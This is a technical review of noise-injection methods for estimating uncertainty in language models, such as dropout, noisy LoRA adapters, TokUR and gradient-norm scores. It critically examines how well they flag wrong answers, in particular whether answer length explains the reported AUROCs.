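Developers tend to train large language models without dropout, so operators usually have to add the noise after training. Doyle (2025) explains in *BayesLoRA* that developers rely instead on huge training sets, weight decay and normalization. An operator can still apply dropout to such a model, or choose another kind of noise.

### Dropout in a model that never had it

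Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, applied dropout to Llama, a family of open models from Meta that has no dropout layers. A dropout rate of only 1% lowered accuracy from 70.11% to 67.50%. Engineers commonly train with rates of 10% or more. Training with dropout teaches a network to work with missing units, but Llama wasn't trained that way, so some of the disagreement between its passes would come from damage rather than uncertainty about the question.

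Dropout suits older and smaller models better. BERT, which classifies text but doesn't write it, was trained with dropout throughout. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) turns dropout back on in BERT-type classifiers at three rates: 0.1 for the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens), 0.2 for the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It also measures how much each token's embedding varies between passes and reduces the influence of unstable tokens on attention, so the noise changes the prediction as well as providing a score.

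Hossain and colleagues report that moderate changes to the dropout rates make little difference to calibration, but their tests of ordinary MC dropout, without the change to attention, suggest that the choice of rates can matter. Average calibration error on three language tasks was 0.107 with dropout off. It fell slightly, to 0.101, with a rate of 0.1 everywhere, but rose slightly above the no-dropout level, to 0.116, with the three separate, higher rates.

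### Noise in a small adapter

Many operators fine-tune a model for their own task, and fine-tuning gives them another place to put the noise. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each trained matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows. The correction, or adapter, then has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million numbers in $W_0$. Many LoRA programs use dropout in the adapter during fine-tuning. Doyle leaves it on afterwards, so every pass uses the same pretrained weights with a different random part of the adapter.

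The weakness of this method is that the adapter contributes nothing when an input $x$ gives $Ax = 0$, so dropping parts of the adapter produces no spread. Doyle tested adapters of rank 64 on DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT whose layers are 768 numbers wide. In one such layer, 704 of the 768 independent input directions have no effect on the adapter. An input gets a spread of exactly zero only if it falls within these directions in every layer, but Doyle expects most random unfamiliar inputs to come close to them in any one layer. In the DistilBERT test, a sentence of gibberish got a slightly smaller variance than a lukewarm film review.

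Other methods give the adapter's weights a probability distribution. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes BLoB as learning a Gaussian mean and standard deviation for each entry of $A$ during fine-tuning, while $B$ is the same in every pass. Training-Free Bayesianization starts from a finished adapter. It gives the noise equal variance in all the directions the adapter covers, and searches for the largest variance that doesn't harm the adapter's performance too much. Laplace-LoRA also starts from a finished adapter, but sets the noise from the curvature of the training loss, so the noise is small where a small change in the weights would make the model fit its data much worse.

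Data help set the width of these distributions, so they have a better claim to be posteriors than dropout at a hand-picked rate. But they capture only the uncertainty that the fine-tuning data left unresolved. The pretrained weights stay fixed, so, as Doyle acknowledges, the methods don't correct any overconfidence in them. A model that answers a history question from its pretraining may be badly wrong without the adapter showing any uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers have tested these methods mostly on classification and multiple-choice questions, not on long written solutions.

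### Noise in the activations

Liu and colleagues leave the weight matrices alone and add a random vector to the activations. They nevertheless describe this as disturbing the parameters, and for a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias, it is easy to see why:

$$(Wh + b) + \epsilon = Wh + (b + \epsilon)$$

Adding $\epsilon$ to a layer's output is the same as adding $\epsilon$ to the layer's bias, which is one of the network's parameters. A layer without a bias has an implicit bias of zero, so the same holds for it.

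Weight-noise sampling works only if the noise $\epsilon$ stays the same from token to token. Liu et al. draw the noise once per answer and keep it fixed, so each answer comes from a single altered network. You et al. add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, so no single set of weights would produce their reasoning chains.

Changing a bias disturbs a layer in only a limited way, because it shifts the output by the same amount for every input, whereas changing the matrix can affect one input strongly and another hardly at all. But changing a bias requires no training data or dropout layers. Liu and colleagues also keep ordinary token sampling on, so the variety among their answers comes from both sources of randomness. They report that this combination finds false answers better than token sampling alone.

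### TokUR, step by step

Zhang and colleagues' own method, TokUR, adds noise directly to the weight matrices and needs no fine-tuning. It scores a single answer that the model has written, whereas Liu and colleagues compare several answers to the same question.

The noise goes into the query and key matrices of every attention layer. These matrices determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token when it processes the current one. For each matrix $W_0$, the program first computes a singular value decomposition:

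$$W_0 = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$$

This splits the matrix into separate channels. Each channel picks up one direction of the input (a column of $V$), multiplies it by a number in $d$, and sends the result out along one direction of the output (a column of $U$). The strongest channels come first. The program keeps the first eight columns of $U$, written $U'$, and draws a matrix $\epsilon$ with eight columns of independent Gaussian numbers, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1. The disturbed matrix is

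$$W = W_0 + U'\epsilon^\top$$

When the layer receives an input $h$, its output moves by $U'(\epsilon^\top h)$, a random shift along eight directions with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the length of $h$ in each. The distribution of the shift doesn't depend on the direction of $h$, so the noise can't vanish for some inputs, as it can with Doyle's adapters. If one answer gets a larger spread than another, the main reason must be that the rest of the network reacts more strongly to the shift.

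The model writes its answer with the undisturbed weights, so the procedure can't make the answer worse. To score a token, the program draws two sets of noisy weights and gives both noisy networks the question and the answer up to that point. Each returns a probability distribution for the next token. From the two distributions and their average, the program computes total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by the entropy formula. It then draws new noise for the next token, and finally adds up the scores:

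$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(H[\bar p_t] - \tfrac12\bigl(H[p_{1,t}] + H[p_{2,t}]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

This is the epistemic version, and the operator can sum the other two quantities in the same way. Suppose the two noisy networks disagree at two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as in the earlier example, and agree everywhere else. The answer scores 2 × 0.368, or 0.736 nats. Because the terms are never negative, a long answer tends to score higher than a short one. Zhang and colleagues divide by length when they choose between candidate solutions, but not when they look for wrong ones.

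The noise distribution is called an approximate posterior. The training data influence its centre, which is the trained matrix, and its eight directions, which are derived from that matrix. But the strength, the rank and the choice of matrices are settings, so the score is best understood as a measure of how sensitive each token is to one particular kind of weight noise.

### One draw for each token or for the whole answer

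A network with altered weights might get a fact wrong in the first line of a solution and then reason consistently from that error. TokUR can't reproduce this, because it draws new noise at every token and its noisy networks always process text written by the original model. If the noise would have led to a different method in the first line, the score measures disagreement at the word where the two methods diverge, but doesn't reflect the answer that the other method would have reached.

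Drawing new weights at every token can also count one disagreement many times. Suppose the noise produces one of two networks with equal probability, and one always writes "A A A" and the other "B B B". If one draw lasts for the whole answer, the first letter identifies the network, the other two add no uncertainty, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the program draws again at every token, each letter is a new even choice between A and B, and the mutual information sums to 2.079 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that the summed score equals, on average, the model's uncertainty about the question, but they define that uncertainty with new weights at every token.

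They use fresh draws because, they argue, a single draw for a whole sequence doesn't fit the way language models generate text, one token at a time. Liu and colleagues' method shows that a single draw can be used for a whole sequence, at least when each noisy network writes its own answer.

Zhang and colleagues also compared fresh draws with held draws. They had a small Llama model with about a billion weights produce many solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then kept the best-scoring tenth of the solutions and took a vote among them. Fresh draws gave higher accuracy for all three kinds of uncertainty, and their accuracy rose faster as the number of solutions grew.

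The test was about picking good solutions out of many, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to trust a single one. It also gave fresh draws an advantage unrelated to the theory. If the number of samples stayed at two, as the description of the test implies, a 200-token solution got 400 sets of noisy weights with fresh draws and only two with held draws. Held draws may have lost only because two networks are too few. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of draws, or at least the same computing time.

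### How strong the noise should be

The operator has to find a noise strength between zero and the point where the network stops working. With no noise, the passes are identical, so epistemic uncertainty is zero and total uncertainty is the entropy of a single ordinary pass. With so much noise that the network no longer works, the passes disagree about everything.

Zhang and colleagues varied the noise strength $\sigma$ on the same small Llama model, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Average uncertainty rose steadily at first, then sharply once $\sigma$ passed about 0.2. They take the jump as a sign that the noisy weights have moved too far from the trained ones for the estimates to be meaningful. With very weak noise, epistemic uncertainty was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. Very strong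 noise made all three scores worse at this, and they settled on $\sigma = 0.1$.

In theory, weak noise shouldn't make a ranking by epistemic uncertainty worse. Halving a small $\sigma$ cuts every score to about a quarter, which leaves the order unchanged. But language models usually run at a precision of two or three significant digits, and rounding may erase the differences between nearly identical passes. That could explain the poor result, although Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

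The value 0.1 is in the units of the weights, which differ in size from model to model. Zhang and colleagues used it for two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights, but a strength that is safe for those could be harmful or useless in a much larger model. An operator with a new model can raise the strength in small steps and look for the point where uncertainty jumps, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The operator can also check whether the noisy networks still solve about as many problems as the original. The 1% dropout that lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points would fail that check in many applications. If the operator then tunes the strength to get the best AUROC, the final evaluation needs a separate set of questions.

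### Equal noise in every direction

A true posterior would be narrow for weights that the training data tightly constrain and wide for the rest. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) defend using equal noise in all directions, even though this seems to reflect ignorance of the posterior's shape.

They start from the approximation that a small change in the weights changes a probability in proportion to its gradient $g$, the list of slopes of that probability with respect to each weight. If the weights vary with covariance $\Sigma$, then

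$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta\,[p(y \mid x, \theta)] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g, \qquad \text{and with } \Sigma = \sigma^2 I, \quad \mathrm{Var}_\theta\,[p(y \mid x, \theta)] \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

When every weight gets the same amount of noise, the spread depends only on the length of the gradient. For two weights with slopes 0.3 and 0.4, and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each, the variance is 0.1² × (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.0025, so the probability has a standard deviation of 0.05. This method needs no sampling, because a program can compute the gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

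To use unequal noise, an operator would have to estimate $\Sigma$ from data. Developers seldom release their training data, so the operator would need a substitute, which Grünefeld and colleagues argue brings its own bias. Weights that matter for the topics in the substitute data will look well determined, so the method will produce low uncertainty estimates for those topics even if the original training hardly covered them.

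They tested this by fine-tuning DistilBERT to sort posts from 20 online newsgroups, then estimating the covariance from posts on one theme at a time. They compared the resulting uncertainties with those from the full data, scaled so that an even match would give 1 for every theme. With only the computing posts, uncertainty was 0.28 on computing and 1.88 on the politics and religion groups. With equal noise, it stayed between 0.75 and 1.25. Equal noise also matched the full data's ranking more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962 for the single themes. Combining themes usually helped, but only three of the ten combinations gave a more even result than equal noise. A representative sample of all the themes did better still, so a developer who has the original training data has less reason to use equal noise.

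The other main argument for equal noise is about network size. In large networks the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. Engineers invert the curvature to get a covariance, after adding a constant in every direction to keep the inversion stable. In the flat directions the constant outweighs the curvature, so the resulting noise is close to equal. This explains why elaborate estimates often bring little improvement, but the near-equality partly reflects the constant that engineers chose. Weight decay gives the argument some independent support. It amounts to a prior that is equally wide in every direction, and the posterior keeps that width where the data don't constrain the weights.

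Grünefeld and colleagues tested the approximation against slow but accurate sampling from the posterior on small artificial problems. Rank correlations on six classification problems ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a problem with concentric rings, the match was good for the smallest networks, got worse at intermediate sizes, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. They extended the comparison to about 100 million weights using a reference method that needs less computation, and the correlation stayed above 0.96. This was an easier test, because the reference method treats the weights as independent of one another, as equal noise does. On a nonlinear curve-fitting problem, equal noise reached 0.81 and a covariance based on curvature reached 0.97. The language models that people want to monitor have billions of weights, and nobody has an accurate posterior to compare with at that size.

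The gradient formula also makes clear what separate scores for each token leave out. For an answer of $T$ tokens with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_T$, Grünefeld and colleagues use the variance of the average probability, which is proportional to

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac1T\sum_t g_t \Bigr\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{t\neq s} g_t^\top g_s\Bigr)$$

The second sum is positive when a change in the weights tends to raise or lower the tokens' probabilities together. Keeping the same noise for a whole answer includes this effect, which drawing new noise at every token would remove.

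This only partly supports TokUR. It adds equally strong noise along eight directions in each query and key matrix and none elsewhere. For comparison, a query matrix in the larger Llama model has 4,096 output directions. Zhang and colleagues tested different noise strengths but not different ranks or matrices, so there is little evidence that these are the right places to add noise.

### Access, cost and sampling error

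The methods need different degrees of access to the model. Activation noise requires only a way to alter the computation between layers. TokUR requires access to the query and key matrices, and the gradient method also requires running the network backward, which takes more memory. Adapters require fine-tuning on suitable training data. Customers of a closed model would have to rely on the provider to calculate the score and report it honestly.

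Each sampling pass can take much longer than an ordinary run. Hossain and colleagues ran ten passes of their BERT method one after another, which took 1,427 milliseconds per batch of inputs, compared with 63 for a single ordinary pass. That is 22.7 times as long, or about 2.3 times as long per pass. The extra steps in the attention layers presumably account for some of the difference. Hossain and colleagues recommend the method for work that can wait, or for inputs that a faster test has already marked as risky.

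Running the passes side by side saves time if the noisy networks can share one copy of the weights. Liu and colleagues do this by giving each member of a batch its own noise vector. Low-rank noise also lets the networks share weights, because the program can compute $W_0h$ as usual and add the small correction separately. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each noisy version needs about 33,000 extra numbers instead of another 17 million. Zhang and colleagues have built TokUR into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but still consider repeated sampling an obstacle to real-time use. The gradient method needs no repeated sampling, and Grünefeld and colleagues measured it at 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample further answers.

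Using few passes saves compute but makes the estimate of the spread unreliable. Hossain and colleagues saw little improvement in calibration beyond five passes, but calibration depends on the average prediction, which stabilizes with far fewer passes than the spread does. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the typical error in a variance estimated from $M$ passes is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ times the true variance, or about 140% with two passes, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. These errors matter less when the true spreads are very different, since a tenfold difference between two answers will often show up even in a rough estimate.

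TokUR can work with two samples because it adds up many rough estimates. Over 200 tokens that contribute equally, an error of 140% per token shrinks to about 10% for the sum. If five tokens account for nearly all the disagreement, the error is still about 63%. Zhang and colleagues list high variance among the problems they haven't solved. When a model answers in a single token without written steps, there is only one estimate, and by the same formula the operator would need about 200 passes to bring the error down to 10%.

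## Testing whether the score finds wrong answers for the right reason

A high AUROC means that wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones, but the score could be tracking something much simpler than missing knowledge, such as answer length. An overseer who knew that could count words instead of running noisy networks. They would also know when not to rely on the score, for example when a model writes only its final answer.

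Zhang and colleagues report enough comparisons to check this for TokUR, which adds up the disagreement between noisy networks over all the tokens of a written answer.

### Long answers get high scores

In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the Llama model with about a billion weights wrote one solution to each problem in MATH500 and got 25.6% right. TokUR's total uncertainty separated the wrong answers from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.806. They compared this with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, and counted a low value as doubt. This baseline needs no noise, but its AUROC was only 0.554.

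The comparison is uneven because it sums TokUR's scores over the tokens but averages the log-likelihoods. Summing the log-likelihoods too, as an appendix does, raises their AUROC to 0.794, so nearly all of the gap came from summing instead of averaging. Ranking answers by length alone, with the longest treated as the most doubtful, gives an AUROC of 0.763.

The same tests were run on 1,300 GSM8K problems, of which the model solved 44%, and on 5,000 harder problems from the DeepScaleR collection, of which it solved 14%.

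| AUROC for finding wrong answers | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, summed | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.836 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, summed | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Log-likelihood, summed | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Total uncertainty, per token | 0.571 | 0.709 | 0.562 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, per token | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
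| Log-likelihood, per token | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |

Suppose every token adds 0.02 nats to the score. A right answer of 100 tokens then scores 2 nats and a wrong answer of 200 tokens scores 4, although the model's uncertainty per token is the same in both.

The appendix includes a more extreme example, Self-Certainty, a confidence score that measures how far the model's probabilities at each token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. When the score is averaged over the tokens, its AUROC on MATH500 is 0.712. When it is summed, the AUROC falls to 0.238, far below chance. The sum adds positive numbers of similar size, so it is little more than a token count, and the longest answers look the most confident. Reversing that ranking gives 0.762, almost exactly the AUROC for length alone. The same holds on GSM8K (0.656 against 0.657) and on DeepScaleR (0.787 for both).

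Zhang and colleagues don't explain why wrong answers run longer, but their prompt is one likely cause. They told the model to give a concise solution to problems of one or two steps and a step-by-step layout for anything longer. Hard problems therefore get longer answers, and the model gets more of the hard problems wrong. A model struggling to solve a problem may also repeat itself or start again before answering. Length is a weaker signal on GSM8K, which fits the first explanation, because its school problems mostly take a few steps and so length can vary less with difficulty.

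Length is a useful signal for overseers on these problems, but they can measure it without weight-noise sampling. It also depends on the prompt and on how the developer trained the model to write. If a new version of the model writes longer answers to easy problems, the signal weakens even if the model's ability to solve problems hasn't changed.

### What the noise adds

Summed total uncertainty has an AUROC about 0.01 higher than summed log-likelihood on all three datasets, and the gap is about the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A single gap of that size would be weak evidence, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02 on MATH500, where 128 answers were right and 372 were wrong. But the gap is in the same direction in all six comparisons, which makes it harder to dismiss as chance.

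But the lead may not come from the noise. The entropy of the model's ordinary output, averaged over the tokens without any noise, gives AUROCs of 0.571, 0.712 and 0.561 on the three datasets. Total uncertainty, averaged the same way, gives 0.571, 0.709 and 0.562. These are so close that total uncertainty is probably ordinary entropy plus a little noise. If so, summed entropy from a single ordinary pass would do about as well as TokUR's best score. Zhang and colleagues don't report the AUROC for summed entropy, which would show whether the lead comes from the noise.

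The epistemic part depends directly on the noise. When it is averaged per token, its AUROC is 0.06 higher than log-likelihood's on MATH500 and 0.08 higher on DeepScaleR, but 0.03 lower on GSM8K. So on the two harder sets, disagreement between noisy networks carries some information that the probability of the written tokens doesn't. That information is weak, since the highest of these AUROCs is only 0.621.

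Two scores that use no noise, only the probabilities the model already computes, do better. Averaged Self-Certainty reaches 0.712, 0.734 and 0.719 on the three datasets. DeepConf, which averages the log-probabilities of the leading candidates at each token, does about as well on the two harder datasets and reaches 0.757 on GSM8K, slightly above even TokUR's summed score. With the larger Llama, DeepConf leads on GSM8K by 0.833 to 0.810.

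Averaging over tokens is an imperfect way to remove the effect of length. If a model gets stuck and fills half a page with repetition, most of those tokens are easy to predict, which lowers the wrong answer's average uncertainty. The per-token figures may therefore understate how much the noise contributes. A better test would compare wrong and right answers of nearly the same length.

### Aleatoric and epistemic scores that behave alike

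Mathematics problems contain little ambiguity, so if TokUR's epistemic score measures missing knowledge, it should find wrong answers to them better than the aleatoric score does.

On MATH500, the small Llama's aleatoric score has an AUROC of 0.806, the same as total uncertainty to three decimal places, and its epistemic score has 0.797. On DeepScaleR, the aleatoric score has 0.835 and the epistemic score 0.829. Much of this similarity comes from length, which strongly affects every summed score. But the aleatoric score also does better with two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, where its AUROC is between 0.03 and 0.08 higher than the epistemic score's on all three datasets.

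These results give an overseer no reason to take a high epistemic score as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, because the aleatoric score, which is meant to measure irreducible noise, finds errors at least as well. The most likely reason is that, in mathematics, much of what the formula counts as aleatoric is also missing knowledge. The results don't refute the theory behind the decomposition.

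The results were even less favourable in a test of factual writing. The test used FactScore, which breaks generated text into single facts and checks each one. Zhang and colleagues ranked texts from the 3-billion-weight Qwen by each uncertainty score and kept the half with the least uncertainty. Without selection, 52% of the facts were correct. Selecting by aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 62%. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45%, even though that score is meant to detect missing knowledge, which should be the main cause of factual errors. Text length may have distorted this result too, because the scores were sums and the test didn't control for length.

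Some evidence suggests that the two scores measure different things. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on MATH500, aleatoric uncertainty rose markedly and epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. A measure of the model's own instability should behave this way if the extra variety comes only from sampling. The result shows that the scores differ, but not that either one tracks knowledge.

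### Logic puzzles without a length control

TokUR's largest leads outside mathematics are on three kinds of logic puzzle, again with the 3-billion-weight Qwen. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what, its epistemic score reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.42 for averaged log-likelihood. The scores were 0.70 and 0.38 on counting legs, and 0.60 and 0.46 on rotating a coloured cube.

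Zhang and colleagues don't report a length-only score or a summed likelihood for these puzzles, so we can't tell how much of TokUR's lead is due to length. Log-likelihood's AUROCs below 0.5 mean that the model usually gave its wrong answers a higher average probability per token than its right ones. Long, repetitive wrong answers would produce that pattern, and if that was the cause, length alone would have scored well. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, TokUR had no lead, with an AUROC of 0.63 for total uncertainty compared with 0.64 for DeepConf.

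### Comparing steps within one answer

One way to control for answer length is to check whether the score peaks where the reasoning goes wrong within a single answer. Zhang and colleagues show a few examples of this, including one where uncertainty jumps when a model subtracts two numbers in the wrong order. But hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, measured how often uncertainty scores pick out the first wrong step in a solution. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and logic problems, using 300 flawed solutions for each model and problem type. A stronger model, GPT-5.6, marked the first wrong step in each solution, and a human inspector agreed with 94% of the 180 labels checked. Each method then flagged the 10% of steps with the highest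 uncertainty, so picking steps at random would catch the first wrong one about 10% of the time.

With Llama on mathematics problems, TokUR caught the error in 27% of solutions, compared with 19% for ordinary log-likelihood and 20% for entropy. TokUR led both in all six combinations of model and subject, although some leads were within the margin of error. These figures come from rating each step by its most uncertain token, which favours long steps, but TokUR also led for Llama, by 21% to 15%, when Wen and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each step. This is the best evidence that weight noise finds something length and likelihood miss.

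Their own method did better. It adds noise to the embeddings of the question and answer rather than to the weights, and measures how much the log-probability of each written token varies over 20 passes. It caught 40% of first errors on the same Llama solutions. A second version caught 45% by replacing the random noise with one small change to the embeddings, chosen to make the whole answer less probable. Adding noise to the weights may therefore not be the best way to find fragile reasoning, even for someone who has access to them.

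The comparison wasn't quite equal. TokUR used two noise draws, which give a very imprecise score for a single token, while the random embedding noise used 20. Wen and colleagues say two draws worked best for TokUR in their exploration, which is odd because extra draws should only make the estimate steadier. They also settled on a noise strength of 0.001, a hundredth of the value Zhang and colleagues chose. The number of draws can't explain the success of the second version, which uses no random draws.

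TokUR had almost no advantage over log-likelihood in a different test. Wen and colleagues looked for steps that were correct but fragile, meaning that the model often got them wrong when it rewrote them from the same point. Among the steps that TokUR flagged in Llama's mathematics solutions, the riskiest had an average error rate of 23% when rewritten, compared with 22% for log-likelihood and 31% for the researchers' second version.

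They warn that their scores rank steps within an answer and may not be comparable across questions. An overseer deciding which of a thousand answers to refer needs to compare scores across questions.

### Choosing among answers to one question

Difficulty can also be mistaken for uncertainty. Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this by dividing each answer's score by its length, then taking a vote among the best-scoring tenth of a model's answers.

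With 16 answers per problem, the small Llama solved 28.3% of MATH500 using the epistemic score for selection, 27.1% using the aleatoric score and 26.4% using log-likelihood. On GSM8K, it solved 50.4% with the epistemic score and 47.1% with log-likelihood. The epistemic score's lead on MATH500 shrank as the number of answers grew. At 512 answers, it reached 39.6%, compared with 39.0% for log-likelihood and 40.4% for DeepConf. Its lead over log-likelihood held up better with the larger Llama, at 67.0% to 65.0%.

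Neither total length nor question difficulty explains these gains, and on MATH500 the epistemic score does beat the aleatoric one. These gains and TokUR's success in locating errors are the fairest results in its favour. But a tenth of 16 answers is only one or two, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how an ordinary vote among all 16 would have done. In a different test, Wen and colleagues found that a vote among ten answers, with no uncertainty score, raised the larger Llama's accuracy on 100 precalculus problems from 33% to 43%.

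### Noise against temperature sampling

Liu and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They generate ten answers to each question, with fresh activation noise for each, and measure the entropy of the ten final results. The length of the reasoning isn't part of the score. For comparison, they also generate ten answers using temperature sampling alone, so both methods need about the same computation.

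Noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights at temperature 0.5. Accuracy barely changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%, so the noise wasn't damaging the model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether noise only adds variety, which a higher temperature could supply more simply.

| Temperature | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise of strength 0.07 |
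|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.661 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| 0.8 | 0.724 | 0.788 |
| 1.0 | 0.723 | 0.781 |

Without noise, raising the temperature stops helping at about 0.8. Adding noise helps at every temperature, so it does more than substitute for a higher temperature.

The gain appeared with all five models Liu and colleagues tried, which had 2 to 13 billion weights, and on all three sets of questions. It was 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K, 0.01 to 0.03 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and zero to 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. They suggest that the gain is smaller on TriviaQA because uncertainty builds up over several written steps, and TriviaQA answers have none. If so, the method would be less useful where a model writes no steps.

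One weakness of the test is how it defines an error. A question counts as a failure if most of the ten sampled answers are wrong, so the noisy run and the ordinary run are each graded on their own answers. An overseer, however, has to judge one particular answer, usually written by the model without added noise.

Liu and colleagues also compared the entropy from noise alone with the entropy from temperature alone, question by question. The correlation was 0.58, which they take as a sign that the two sources capture different kinds of uncertainty. But ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy, so even two estimates of the same quantity wouldn't correlate perfectly. Running temperature sampling twice with different random seeds and correlating the results would have shown how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is due to chance.

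### Questions of fact and popular misconceptions

The gradient method of Grünefeld and colleagues estimates, without sampling, what weak, equal noise in all the weights would show. They used it on four language models and two sets of questions. TriviaQA has factual questions, such as what Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography was called. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds.

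On TriviaQA the gradient score had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, reached 0.69. On TruthfulQA the gradient score got 0.55, no better than P(True). The best result there was 0.63, from combining the gradient score with a simple aleatoric score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The aleatoric score alone got 0.60 and needs neither noise nor gradients.

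So sensitivity to the weights added about 0.03 on TruthfulQA, which was statistically significant, and 0.01 on TriviaQA, which was not. Grünefeld and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of mistake. A memorised false fact can be as stable as a true one, so small changes to the weights won't change the model's answer. With a misconception, the training data also supports the true answer, so the model's answer changes more easily. The explanation is plausible, but the averages hide large differences between models. For Phi-4, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA, where right answers tended to look more uncertain than wrong ones.

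The relation between score and error also did not carry over from one model to another. When Grünefeld and colleagues learned it from three models and applied it to the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. They conclude that the results vary too much to rely on the method for individual answers.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit on facts in their own FactScore test. The best method, which compared several sampled texts, had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the model. No other method, including TokUR and their own embedding-noise method, scored above 0.72.

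### Controls for a fair test

Figures from separate studies are a poor basis for choosing a method. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before taking the entropy. On TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.757 for this measure without added noise, while Grünefeld and colleagues report 0.56 with a compressed Llama 2 model of the same size. Differences in prompts, model versions and the definition of a wrong answer can evidently matter more than the noise does, so an evaluator has to test the methods on the same answers.

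The evaluator should check length first because it is the easiest to check. They should report the AUROC of the token count alone, then test whether the noise score still separates wrong answers from right ones of similar length. This control matters less if all the answers are only a few tokens long, but then TokUR's high AUROCs on long solutions don't show how well it will work on these short answers.

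The evaluator should combine likelihood and entropy from one ordinary pass in the same way as the noise score, so if one is a sum, all three should be. The comparison should also include Self-Certainty and DeepConf as averages, because they work best that way.

The evaluator should give temperature sampling the same computing time as the noise method and tune the temperature as carefully as the noise strength. Matching the number of passes isn't enough. Wen and colleagues ran 20 noisy passes in 0.9 seconds over a finished answer that had taken 12.8 seconds to write, so temperature sampling couldn't have produced even one more answer in that time. When each noisy network writes its own answer, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, the two methods need about the same computing time and are straightforward to compare.

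Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with several noise seeds and look at individual answers as well as the AUROC. Over three seeds, the AUROC of TokUR's epistemic score for the small Llama on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.008. An AUROC computed over 1,300 problems can stay that steady while many individual scores change. If an answer's score is above the referral threshold with one seed and below it with another, the overseer's decision about that answer depends on chance.

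## Applying it to reasoning that is never written out

Scores such as TokUR's require a written solution because they add up the disagreement at each token. A latent reasoning model writes only its answer, often a single number, so an operator has to disturb the hidden reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Several research groups have done this, but nearly all of them were trying to get more chances at a right answer rather than to detect errors.

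### How a hidden vector becomes the next input

Where an ordinary language model takes in the embedding of the token it has just produced, a latent reasoning model takes in its own last hidden vector. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

$$h_t = F_\theta\bigl(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\bigr)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the question's embeddings, $F_\theta$ is the network, and $g$ either passes the vector on unchanged or applies a learned transformation. GPT-2 needs no transformation because its hidden vectors and embeddings are both 768 numbers long.

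After $K$ steps the model returns to ordinary tokens. The probability of an answer $y$ is then a product with one factor for each answer token:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, e_{1:K}) = \prod_m p_\theta(y_m \mid x, e_{1:K}, y_{<m})$$

The chain has no such factors because each vector follows from the earlier ones by fixed arithmetic. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* that answers sampled at a temperature therefore all start from identical reasoning.

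COCONUT and CODI learn to use the chain differently. COCONUT's training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. In the version Wang and colleagues reproduced, three stages of two vectors each produce the chain of six. CODI learns from a teacher that reasons in words. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it is trained both to answer correctly and to match the teacher's hidden states at particular steps.

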